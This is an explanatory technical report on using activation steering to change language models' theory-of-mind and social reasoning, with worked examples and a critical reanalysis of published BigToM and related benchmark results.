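# Activation steering at selected layers to change how language models reason socially, and its limits

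## What activation steering is and how social reasoning is tested

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A researcher measures how the activations differ between two kinds of text, such as polite and rude replies, and adds that difference back in while the model works on something new. The weights, which were set in training, don't change, so switching off the addition restores the original model. Since 2024, researchers have applied the method to social reasoning. This includes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predict from them what they will do. It also includes using that ability to negotiate, persuade or share money.

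### How text passes through a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, which this report numbers from 0, starting nearest the input. Each layer reads from these lists and adds to their values. A token's running list is called the residual stream, and the list at one layer is called an activation. Early steering work used GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which an activation has 1,600 numbers.

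Each layer makes two additions, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey. First its attention heads, components that move information between token positions, add what they have gathered from other tokens. Then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the result at each position separately and adds its own output:

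activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

The activation at any layer is the sum of the token's starting list of numbers and everything the layers have added so far. Steering is possible because a researcher can add another list of numbers to this sum partway through the model, and every later layer then processes it along with the rest. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

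### Why a direction can stand for a property

An activation of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how to change all the numbers in fixed proportions. Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that some of these directions correspond to properties people care about. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to a 2013 finding that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Adding one fixed vector to the male word's vector therefore gives approximately the female word's vector in both pairs.

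*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three claims covered by the word "linear": a simple classifier can detect the concept from the activations, adding a direction can push the output towards the concept, and activations are mixtures of such directions added together. The first is the easiest to test. Researchers train a probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the concept is present. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the activations contain that information in linear form.

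A good probe does not prove that the model uses the information it finds. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts and replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other. Suppose a model answers "oat milk" after one story and "almond milk" after another. If replacing a single activation changes the first answer to the second, that activation carried something the answer depended on. Steering usually adds the same vector for every text instead of using an activation from one particular text.

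Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak one, that some features are. The strong version is false, because researchers have found models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover a feature that fails the test. Results also depend on how the feature is defined. When researchers probed a model trained on the board game Othello for black and white pieces, the probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim that a feature is a direction is meaningful only for a named model, place in the model, feature and dataset. A reliable direction for sentiment is therefore weak evidence that there is one for "what this character believes".

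### The rule, and a worked example

The basic operation is one line:

h' = h + alpha·v

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, alpha is the strength and h' is the activation that the later layers receive. A negative alpha pushes the model away from the behaviour.

The usual way to get v is by contrast. The researcher collects examples of the behaviour and counterexamples, runs the model on both, and subtracts one average from the other:

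v = (mean activation on examples) − (mean activation on counterexamples)

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed steering vectors from multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once in the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activation at that letter, subtracted one activation from the other, and averaged the differences across questions. Because the rest of the text was identical, the subtraction removed most of what was unrelated to the behaviour. The difference between "A" and "B" also cancels in the average if the behaviour falls on each letter about equally often.

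Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the mean activation is (3, 1) on examples of a behaviour and (1, 2) on counterexamples. Then v = (2, −1). A new text puts the model in the state (2, 1), and the researcher steers with alpha = 0.5:

(2, 1) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (3, 0.5)

Suppose a later layer measures the behaviour by subtracting the second number from the first, which is a readout with weights (1, −1). The readout rises from 2 − 1 = 1 before steering to 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 after it. This increase of 1.5 depends only on alpha and v, so it would be the same for any starting state.

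The example also shows two complications. The first is that the probability doesn't rise in proportion to alpha. If the model converts the readout into a probability along the standard S-shaped logistic curve, the first step raises the probability from about 73% to 92%. Doubling alpha to 1 raises the readout to 4 but the probability only to 98%. *Belief Dynamics* describes a similar pattern in real models, where the effect of steering is roughly linear at small strengths and then tapers off. The second complication is that the layer may hold other readouts, which steering can also change. The first step leaves a readout with weights (1, 2) at 4, because the step is perpendicular to those weights, but it has the side effect of raising a readout with weights (1, 0) from 2 to 3.

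Real vectors also capture unintended features. Models represent many features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from limited data may contain other factors that happened to occur with the target. If the polite examples are also longer, the "politeness" vector will partly encode length. Adding examples reduces random noise but doesn't remove a confound that runs through the whole dataset. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found little further gain from using more than roughly 80 to 100 examples.

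### What a researcher has to decide

Studies that use the additive rule can still differ considerably, for example in which layer they steer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and got the largest effects around layer 13, but the most effective layer differs for other models and behaviours.

Researchers also choose which component of the model to steer. Many studies add the vector to the residual stream, where it can affect all later computation. Others add smaller vectors to the outputs of chosen attention heads, which narrows the intervention but requires researchers to find the right heads.

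The choice of token positions also matters. A vector can be added at the start of the prompt, at every position, or only at positions after the user's prompt, as Panickssery and colleagues did. The last option changes only the activations the model uses to write its response, not those it computes while processing the prompt.

Strength is the hardest of the four to compare. Doubling v and halving alpha gives the same intervention, so "alpha = 2" means little without the length of v. The usable strength also depends on model size. Using the same recipe throughout, Hao and colleagues found that positive steering worked up to a strength of about 2 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and about 6 in the 70-billion-parameter version. At much greater strengths, the models produced gibberish.

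### Cost and access

The obvious alternative to activation steering is to write instructions into the prompt, which needs no other preparation and works on any model that accepts text. *On representation steering*, a Stanford-hosted overview, advises researchers always to start with a prompting baseline. This is good advice, because if researchers compare steering only with the unmodified model, they can't tell whether a one-sentence instruction would have worked as well.

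Fine-tuning is the other alternative, and LoRA is a common way to do it with fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each large one, whose product acts as a correction. For a 1,600 by 1,600 weight matrix, LoRA with an inner dimension of 8 can train 25,600 numbers instead of 2.56 million. It still needs training examples, a measure of error and repeated backward passes, which calculate how each trainable number should change.

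Making a contrastive vector requires only forward passes, which means running the model on text without training it. Panickssery and colleagues made one in under five minutes on a single graphics processor, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. They fine-tuned the whole model, so the gap would probably be smaller with LoRA. Steering adds almost no computation when the model runs, since each steered position needs only one extra addition. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the small amount of data required as one of the method's advantages and notes that researchers can combine steering with prompting.

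Activation steering requires access to a model's internal activations. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, adding a vector at layer 13 takes a few lines of code. *Implementing activation steering*, a beginner's guide from 2024, does this with "hooks", small functions that intercept a layer's output before it reaches the next layer. A company that offers its model only through a text interface normally does not expose the activations, so outside researchers have worked almost entirely on open models, mostly small ones.

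Steering and changing weights are not always distinct. The same guide shows that adding a fixed vector in parts of a layer with the right structure is mathematically the same as changing that layer's bias, a constant the model already adds. Some researchers also use "steering" for methods that train LoRA matrices against a target inside the model, but these methods belong with fine-tuning in terms of the resources they require.

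### Where the method came from

Steering grew out of controlled text generation. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) begins its history of the method with the Plug-and-Play Language Model of 2020, which used a separate classifier to adjust activations. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues searched for steering vectors directly, but had to run an optimisation for each one. The method that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues described in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) needed no optimisation. They subtracted the model's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to its activations for the prompt "I hate you because", which the model then completed with a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than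 90%.

Other groups developed similar methods in 2023. Li and colleagues shifted selected attention heads towards truthful answers, and Zou and colleagues grouped several techniques under the name "representation engineering". At the end of the year, Panickssery and colleagues replaced Turner's single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) then extended this work to social reasoning. They looked inside a 7-billion-parameter model for representations of what a story's character believes, and tried to strengthen them.

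### The barista and the swapped milk

The Sally-Anne task is the classic test of whether children understand other minds. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the toy was moved. Famous stories like this are poor tests of whether steering has improved a language model's grasp of other minds, because they may have been in its training data. Models that pass the original have also failed after small changes to the wording.

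Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) built a larger and more controlled test set, BigToM, in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. They wrote a causal template in which a character wants something, sees something and forms a belief, and then an event changes the world. They had GPT-4 fill in the template 200 times. Each filled template yields 25 test items, for a total of 5,000.

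In one of them a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In the true-belief version Noor sees the swap; in the false-belief version she does not. The question is what Noor believes is in the pitcher. Zhu and colleagues used the same stories for probing, pairing each version with two statements and labelling every pair twice, once from Noor's point of view and once from that of an all-knowing reader:

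| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains... | True according to Noor | True in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | oat milk | Yes | No |

The design blocks some shortcuts. Predicting the "according to Noor" column requires combining whether Noor missed the swap with which milk the statement mentions, since neither fact helps on its own. False-belief questions alone would be a much less reliable test, because a model that failed to track the swap would still correctly answer "oat milk". Gandhi and colleagues therefore credit a false-belief answer only when the model also gets the true-belief version right.

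BigToM has three main kinds of question. Forward-belief questions require inferring what a character believes from what she saw, and forward-action questions require predicting what she will do as a result. Backward-belief questions require inferring a belief from an action. These are hard even for people, who scored 82% on the true-belief version and 72% on the false-belief one. The early-2023 GPT-4 got nearly every forward-belief question right. GPT-3.5 predicted actions correctly in 97% of true-belief stories but only 19% of false-belief ones, so it could follow the stories but had trouble with false beliefs. Many small open models show the same kind of gap, so steering has room to improve their performance.

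Gandhi and colleagues report that about 3% of BigToM's items contain commonsense errors, and they acknowledge that many items share the same sentence structure. A steering vector computed from these stories could therefore reflect the template's phrasing as much as belief, and testing it on more stories from the same template would not reveal the problem.

### Campsites and garden tours

In conversation, people reveal what they want bit by bit, change their minds and sometimes bluff. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses 395 dialogues in which pairs of people played campsite neighbours and bargained over food, water and firewood. For each round, annotators recorded how each camper ranked the three items (desire) and how each thought the other ranked them (belief). Intention was defined as the purpose of each utterance, such as finding out the other's preferences or appealing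 to fairness. The dataset has about 13,800 questions.

The campers' beliefs about each other can change during these dialogues. In one, the first camper thinks after three rounds that the second most wants food. The second camper then settles for three packages of firewood and one of food, so the correct answer about the first camper's belief changes to firewood. Early in a dialogue, the correct answer is often that nothing is known yet, but models tended to name an item anyway. People identified the full ranking in 91% of cases for both desire and belief. The best model at the time, GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting, did so in 63% of cases for desire and 58% for belief.

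Those scores depended heavily on format. GPT-4 got 20% right when Chan and colleagues asked for the desires as a single ranking, and 63% when they put the three preference questions in one prompt. A steering vector that only helped a model handle an awkward format could therefore seem to improve its understanding of people.

The second set, *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), has 525 dialogues across 35 domains. In each, one person's desire stays fixed while they try to persuade another, who may change their mind. For example, Bob wants Alice to join a botanical garden tour, but Alice would rather go shopping. GPT-4o identified the persuader's desire 99% of the time. It scored 50% on the desires of people in Alice's position, which shift from turn to turn, and an average over both roles would hide most of that failure. People scored 85% on these desires, and guessing would give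 33%.

Yu and colleagues also went beyond mental states with "application" questions, in which the model predicts which strategy the persuader will use next (such as stressing that the flowers are rare or suggesting shopping afterwards) and whether a given strategy will work. This comes closer to using an understanding of someone, but the model is still choosing from a list of answers about a conversation between other people. Chan and colleagues note the same limitation in their own benchmark, where the model is a passive observer.

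### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

A language model can correctly identify what someone wants but fail to use that information when replying to them. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) illustrates this with a campsite negotiation. When asked what the other camper wants, the model correctly answers firewood, but when told simply to continue negotiating, it offers water. It makes a suitable offer only when the prompt explicitly tells it to consider the other camper's mental state.

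A test of action requires the model to write the next line of the dialogue or make a decision that affects another player, and somebody has to judge the result. This is harder to score than a multiple-choice answer because several replies may be good, and a pleasant one may still be a poor bargain. A higher score on the barista stories shows that steering changed the model's answers about Noor's beliefs, but finding out whether the same model would offer the firewood requires a separate test.

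## Steering attention heads along belief directions

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, made the first detailed attempt to steer how models track beliefs. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, small open models that are now long out of date. A follow-up, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), called the study an important first step but noted that it covered few models and settings. Later researchers have extended the method from text to video.

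### Reading beliefs from attention heads

Zhu and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on BigToM stories, each followed by a statement, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each input produced 1,024 lists of 128 numbers. For each head, they trained one probe for the protagonist's view and one for the view of the all-knowing reader, or "oracle".

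The oracle's view was easy to read from many heads. The best one, in layer 14, averaged 97.8% accuracy over 100 random splits of the data. For the protagonist's view, most heads did no better than guessing. The best reached 78.3%, and the top ten were all in layer 10.

The protagonist's view is harder to read because it depends on a combination of facts. If a head's output recorded only whether Noor saw the swap and which milk the statement names, a linear probe could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. The top ten heads beat 75% by only 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The differences were statistically significant, but the test re-split one set of stories 100 times, so it probably understates the uncertainty about new stories. Non-linear probes did better, which suggests that part of the information doesn't lie along a single direction.

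A third probe predicted both labels at once, which gives four possible combinations: true for both the protagonist and the oracle, true for only the protagonist, true for only the oracle, or false for both. The best head, in layer 12, reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe learns a separate set of weights for each combination, and each set defines a direction. The important one for steering is "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle", called the joint direction below. In the barista story, this combination applies when Noor missed the swap and the statement says that the pitcher contains oat milk.

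### From a probe to an intervention

The steering rule comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, who developed it to make models more truthful. The researcher ranks all heads by probe accuracy and keeps the top K. Zhu and colleagues used K = 16 for Mistral, fewer than 2% of its heads. During generation, each selected head's output changes as follows:

new output = output + alpha·sigma·theta

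Here theta is the direction, taken from the probe's weights, and sigma is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. The strength alpha therefore counts standard deviations, and a head whose output normally varies a lot gets a larger push. For the layer as a whole, the rule is:

x' = x + Σ Q(Att(P·x) + alpha·sigma·theta)

The sum runs over all heads in the layer. P compresses the residual stream x into the head's smaller space, Att brings in information from other tokens, and Q expands the result back to full size. For heads outside the top K, theta is zero. The MLP then processes x' as usual, and the same addition happens for every token the model writes.

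The added terms don't depend on the text, so they are the same whether or not Noor saw the swap. As Li and colleagues point out, the terms add up to one constant vector per layer. Head-level steering is therefore a special case of the basic rule h' = h + alpha·v, with v built from a few chosen heads.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the steering direction theta. Their unsteered model scored 30.5% on a combined measure of truthful and informative answers. Steering along the probe weights raised this to 34.8%, and steering along the difference between the mean activations on true and false answers raised it to 42.3%. Zhu and colleagues used probe weights, so a mean-difference vector at the same heads might have worked better.

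### Results on BigToM

Zhu and colleagues tested each model on 100 stories, each in a true-belief and a false-belief version. The both-correct score is the share of stories in which the model answered both versions correctly. These are the results for forward-belief questions:

| Steering direction | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both correct | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both correct |
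|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Towards protagonist | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Away from oracle | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Joint direction | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Steering Mistral towards the protagonist's view did not help. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the much stronger oracle signal masked it, which fits the improvement from steering away from the oracle. The joint direction, which does both, had by far the largest effect. It doubled false-belief accuracy but lowered true-belief accuracy by ten points. The both-correct score of 0.58 was slightly above the 0.53 of an unsteered GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 scored 0.97 without steering.

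DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy rose almost as much, from 0.47 to 0.74, but its both-correct score rose only from 0.37 to 0.38, less than with a random direction. Judged by false-belief accuracy alone, steering would seem to have worked about equally well on both models.

### Changing the preferred answer

A constant vector can raise false-belief accuracy without helping a model tell the two versions apart. For example, a model might choose between "oat milk" and "almond milk" by the sign of a single readout, where a positive value means oat milk, the out-of-date answer.

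Suppose the readout is −1 when Noor misses the swap and −3 when she sees it. The unsteered model answers "almond milk" both times. If steering adds 2, the readouts become +1 and −1, and both answers are right. The model already distinguished the two versions internally, but its preference for the pitcher's current contents kept that difference from changing its answer.

Now suppose the readouts are −0.9 and −1.1. Adding 2 gives +1.1 and +0.9, so the model switches from always answering "almond milk" to always answering "oat milk". On stories like this one, false-belief accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, true-belief accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, and the both-correct score stays at 0%. The both-correct score is useful because a model can't raise it by swapping one fixed answer for the other.

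Signal-detection theory has names for these two quantities. Sensitivity, or d', measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case, and the criterion, c, measures how reluctant they are to give a particular response. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

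The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. On BigToM, a hit is naming the out-of-date state when the character missed the change, and a false alarm is naming it when she saw the change. For Mistral, steering along the joint direction lowers the criterion from 1.04 to 0.31 and raises sensitivity from 1.20 to 1.45. Lowering the criterion that far without changing sensitivity would have raised average accuracy from 64% to about 72%. Accuracy actually rose to 75.5%, so most of the improvement is what one would expect from correcting a lopsided preference for one answer.

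Steering has had similar effects on other kinds of decision. Dong and colleagues studied whether models recognise when they should act, for example by calling a software tool. Steering a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model increased how often it called the tool from 37% to 55% of cases, but accuracy fell by about three points. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a model that rates hazards in images towards fear. The model's sensitivity fell from 1.52 to 1.03, but its overall score rose because the unsteered model had rarely given a "Red" rating, which was correct for 37 of the 65 test cases.

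### The answers behind the scores

The same formula gives an odd result for DeepSeek. Its sensitivity appears to rise from 0.54 to 0.98, although the both-correct score barely moved. Subtraction from the published scores gives the number of stories with each outcome:

| Out of 100 stories | Mistral, unsteered | Mistral, joint direction | DeepSeek, unsteered | DeepSeek, joint direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
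| Both versions right | 31 | 58 | 37 | 38 |
| Only one version right | 66 | 35 | 46 | 61 |
| Both versions wrong | 3 | 7 | 17 | 1 |

When a model gets only one version of a story right, it has usually given the same state of the world as its answer to both, regardless of what the character saw. Steering made this less common in Mistral and more common in DeepSeek. DeepSeek's average accuracy still rose because it stopped getting both versions wrong.

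It would be strange for a model choosing by content to get both versions of a story wrong, because it would have to attribute knowledge to the characters who missed the event and ignorance to those who saw it. A model that favours one letter could easily do so when both versions have the same correct letter. If it always chose option b, for example, it would get both versions right when the answer was b and both wrong when it was a. Zhu and colleagues list every answer that steering changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Sixteen stories appear in these lists in both versions, and each has the same correct letter in both.

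DeepSeek's changed answers suggest such a preference, since 56 of the 59 went from b to a. Some of the unsteered model's 37 correct pairs may therefore have come from a bias toward b, in which case the flat both-correct score hides some real improvement. A stricter test would present each question with the options in both orders and credit a pair only if all four answers were correct.

Mistral's gains don't have this problem, since 18 of its 33 newly correct false-belief answers were option a and 15 were option b. But in 13 of the 33, more than a third of the headline gain, the unsteered model had already stated the character's belief correctly and attached the wrong letter. In one story, a fox steals the eggs from Carlos's henhouse without his noticing. The unsteered model wrote that Carlos "believes the nest contains eggs" but labelled this as option a, which was the option about the theft,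 and steering corrected the label.

In seven of the ten true-belief answers that Mistral lost, the steered model switched to the out-of-date state. For instance, Hiro watches the wind snap the branches off his bonsai tree, but the steered model answered that he believes they are still overgrown, adding "(initially)". In the other three, including Noor's story, it gave the right letter but then continued with other text, and the grader marked the answer wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that such unreadable answers became more common as they increased the steering strength, and that this accounts for part of the drop in true-belief accuracy.

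Answers like "(initially)" suggest that the vector may push the model towards whatever was true earlier in the story, whether or not anyone still believes it. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) studies what such directions represent by comparing beliefs with photographs and computer code.

### Transfer to other questions

If the joint direction captures something general about beliefs, it should also help with questions it was not built for. Zhu and colleagues took the directions from the forward-belief task and applied them to BigToM's forward-action and backward-belief questions. These are the both-correct scores, with the results for directions built on each task itself for comparison:

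| Task and model | Unsteered | Random direction | Transferred direction | Task's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward action, Mistral | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Forward action, DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Backward belief, Mistral | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Backward belief, DeepSeek | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

For predicting actions, directions taken from another task worked about as well as the task's own. They worked much less well for backward beliefs. Mistral gained six points, compared with 25 using the task's own directions, and its true-belief accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.73. DeepSeek did slightly worse than without steering.

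To find out why the directions transferred, Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly each word of a story affected the activations along those directions. The most influential words described the character's desire and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it. All three tasks depend on these facts, but they also share BigToM's phrasing, which could explain the transfer just as well. Tracing how a model gets from these words to an answer requires more tightly controlled material, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes BigToM as lacking the structure for it.

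ToMi, an older benchmark with differently worded stories, is a better test of generality. In one story, Evelyn leaves the cellar, and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. Steering Mistral with the heads and directions from BigToM raised its accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, while a random direction gave 63.3%. The directions therefore carried over to new wording. However, accuracy over all questions rose only from 66.0% to 67.9%, and a general push towards out-of-date answers would produce the same pattern.

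Zhu and colleagues also checked whether steering damaged unrelated abilities. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions across many subjects, Mistral scored 57.5% before steering and 57.7% after. Its scores on three short language tests of grammar, paraphrase and question answering changed by about one point or less. Steering 16 heads at this strength apparently didn't disrupt Mistral's ability to answer short questions, but none of these tests involved writing anything long.

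### Extension to video

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, applied the same formula to models that accept video as well as text. They built GridToM, a set of 1,296 short animations in which two coloured triangles move between three rooms. In one, the yellow triangle sees the white one enter the red room, and yellow then goes into the green room. White then moves to the purple room. Yellow sees this move if it left its door open, but if it closed the door, it should still believe that white is in the red room.

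Some large models had the opposite bias to Mistral's on this test. Given both video and text, GPT-4o answered every false-belief question correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones. A vector that favoured out-of-date answers could only have made GPT-4o's performance worse.

The steering experiments used two models with about 7 billion parameters each. Steering raised LLaVA-Next-Video's both-correct score from 0.8% to 22.0%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing. Qwen2-VL's score rose from 23.6% to 31.2%. People scored 99.8%.

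One of the published figures for Qwen2-VL must be wrong. The paper reports that steering raised its true-belief accuracy by 33.8 points to 60.4%, with false-belief accuracy at 97.4%. Those two scores imply that the model got both versions right in at least 57.8% of cases, but the paper reports 31.2%. If 33.8% was the steered true-belief score rather than the increase, the same calculation gives exactly 31.2%, and the true-belief gain would be about seven points.

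The protagonist direction worked best here, unlike in the text experiments, probably because the two studies defined it differently. For false-belief stories, the GridToM probes learned to separate the character's view of the scene from the all-knowing view, so their protagonist direction already included the contrast that Zhu and colleagues obtained only with the joint probe.

Members of the same group changed the method again for first-person videos of real life. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) probed two models on questions about a person's goals, beliefs and next actions. The activations involved in paying attention to the video were similar across the three kinds of question, but those involved in reasoning about the person differed. The team therefore replaced the single probe direction with separate vectors for each kind of question.

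## Contrastive vectors on false-belief questions, and what changes inside the model

Zhu and colleagues trained probes on more than a thousand attention heads before they could steer Mistral. A contrastive vector needs no probe because it is the difference between two averages. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, added such vectors to twelve models and reported higher false-belief scores in all of them. Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, examined what such a vector changes inside a model. They concluded that the improvement comes from emotional understanding, but their measurements don't establish this.

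### What probes found in twelve models

Bortoletto and colleagues studied six versions of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each as a base model and a chat model) and six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model is trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The researchers used the same BigToM stories and statements as Zhu and colleagues, but probed the residual stream at each layer instead of individual attention heads.

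Probes again found the all-knowing reader's view easily, with 95% accuracy even in the smallest Pythia model. In most models they did well from the first layers onwards. The protagonist's view emerged only in the middle layers, and probe accuracy depended on model size and training. It was around 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama base model but only about 60% in the largest Pythia, which was trained on roughly a seventh as much text. Chat training raised the best layer's accuracy by 20 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama, 11 points in the 13-billion one and 5 points in the largest.

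A probe that can't combine what Noor saw with what the statement claims can score at most 75%. Several Llama models exceeded this limit by a wider margin than Mistral's attention heads had, which is better evidence that a model represents something like "what Noor believes".

Bortoletto and colleagues checked the probes in two ways. First, they shuffled the labels at random, and accuracy fell to chance. This is a weak test because nothing can predict shuffled labels on new stories, and shuffling also removes any link between the labels and the stories' wording. Second, they compressed the activations to a small number of dimensions before training the probes, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. The probes therefore didn't need thousands of adjustable weights, although they could still have relied on BigToM's repeated phrasing.

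They also changed the prompts in ways that left the right answer the same:

- Ten random tokens before the statement generally lowered accuracy for the protagonist's view.
- An unrelated second statement, such as "The water valve is closed", lowered it in every model.
- Adding "In the end" to make clear which moment the statement referred to also tended to lower it, although Bortoletto and colleagues had expected it to help.
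- Stating the character's initial belief in the story raised it.

Accuracy for the all-knowing view stayed at about 95% or higher throughout. The unrelated statement is the hardest case to interpret because the probe reads the last token, which now belongs to the sentence about the valve. The model may still represent Noor's belief at an earlier position. Even so, a steering vector built with one prompt format may work less well with another.

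### Steering gains on three kinds of question

Bortoletto and colleagues built each vector by contrasting correct and incorrect answers to forward-belief questions, and added it at every position after the prompt. They used these same vectors for forward-action and backward-belief questions, and compared them with the head-level method. The table gives the percentage of stories for which each Llama model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right, in the order unsteered / steered at heads / steered with a contrastive vector:

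| Llama 2 model | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 44 / 44 / 54 | 44 / 54 / 54 | 44 / 54 / 54 |
| 7B chat | 55 / 57 / 57 | 37 / 37 / 53 | 55 / 57 / 57 |
| 13B base | 35 / 35 / 66 | 37 / 46 / 55 | 33 / 42 / 59 |
| 13B chat | 47 / 59 / 91 | 38 / 47 / 54 | 31 / 48 / 87 |
| 70B base | 78 / 78 / 95 | 48 / 50 / 73 | 32 / 37 / 83 |
| 70B chat | 56 / 59 / 89 | 52 / 52 / 60 | 52 / 54 / 80 |

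The 13B chat model gives the most convincing result. On forward-belief questions, applying one vector at layer 12 with a strength of 1 raised true-belief accuracy from 84% to 97% and false-belief accuracy from 56% to 94%. Because both rose, the model was not just swapping one fixed answer for another, as can happen when a vector only shifts a preference.

The gains of the 7B base model probably mean much less. Without steering, it got 44% of the true-belief versions right, 44% of the false-belief versions and 44% of the pairs. These three scores can be equal only if the model got both versions of each story right or both wrong, as it would if it always chose the same letter. Always choosing the other letter would score 56%, close to the 54% of pairs that the model got right with steering. Three of the Pythia models also started at 44% on all three scores, and with steering they got between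 54% and 56% of the pairs right. These gains of 10 to 12 points may reflect little more than a switch from one letter to the other. Scores on a single version sometimes rose further, such as to 71% on false beliefs in the 6.9B Pythia base model, but a change in letter preference can raise those scores without helping a model tell the two versions apart.

### How the settings were chosen

Bortoletto and colleagues chose the layer and strength separately for each score. For the 7B base model on forward-belief questions, the true-belief score comes from layer 11, the false-belief score from layer 31 and the both-correct score from layer 0. Two of the "steered" scores have a strength of zero, apparently because no vector beat the unsteered model. They also don't mention a validation set of separate stories for choosing the settings. This suggests that they tuned the settings on the same stories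 they used for scoring, which makes the gains look larger than they would be on new stories.

This bias could account for many of the small gains, but not for a rise from 47% to 91%. The results cover three non-zero strengths (1, 1.5 and 2) at each of 32 layers, or 96 combinations. On 100 stories, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so if 96 useless settings varied independently, the best would typically score about 12 points above their average. The true bias is probably smaller because neighbouring layers give similar results.

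The comparison with head-level steering is also slightly uneven. Probe accuracy determined which heads to steer, and the results list only four steering strengths, including zero, so there were many more chances to find a good setting for the contrastive method. Bortoletto and colleagues also describe only probes with two possible answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues got their largest gains from a joint probe with four. The contrastive method clearly takes less computation, though. For a 70B model it needs 80 vectors, one per layer, while the head-level method needs 5,120 probes.

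### What the vector might represent

Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the vector as a direction for taking another person's perspective. But every pair contrasts a correct answer with an incorrect one, so the vector could also represent correctness in general. Steering raised the 13B base model's true-belief accuracy from 52% to 85%. In true-belief stories, Noor's belief matches reality, so the model can answer without taking her perspective.

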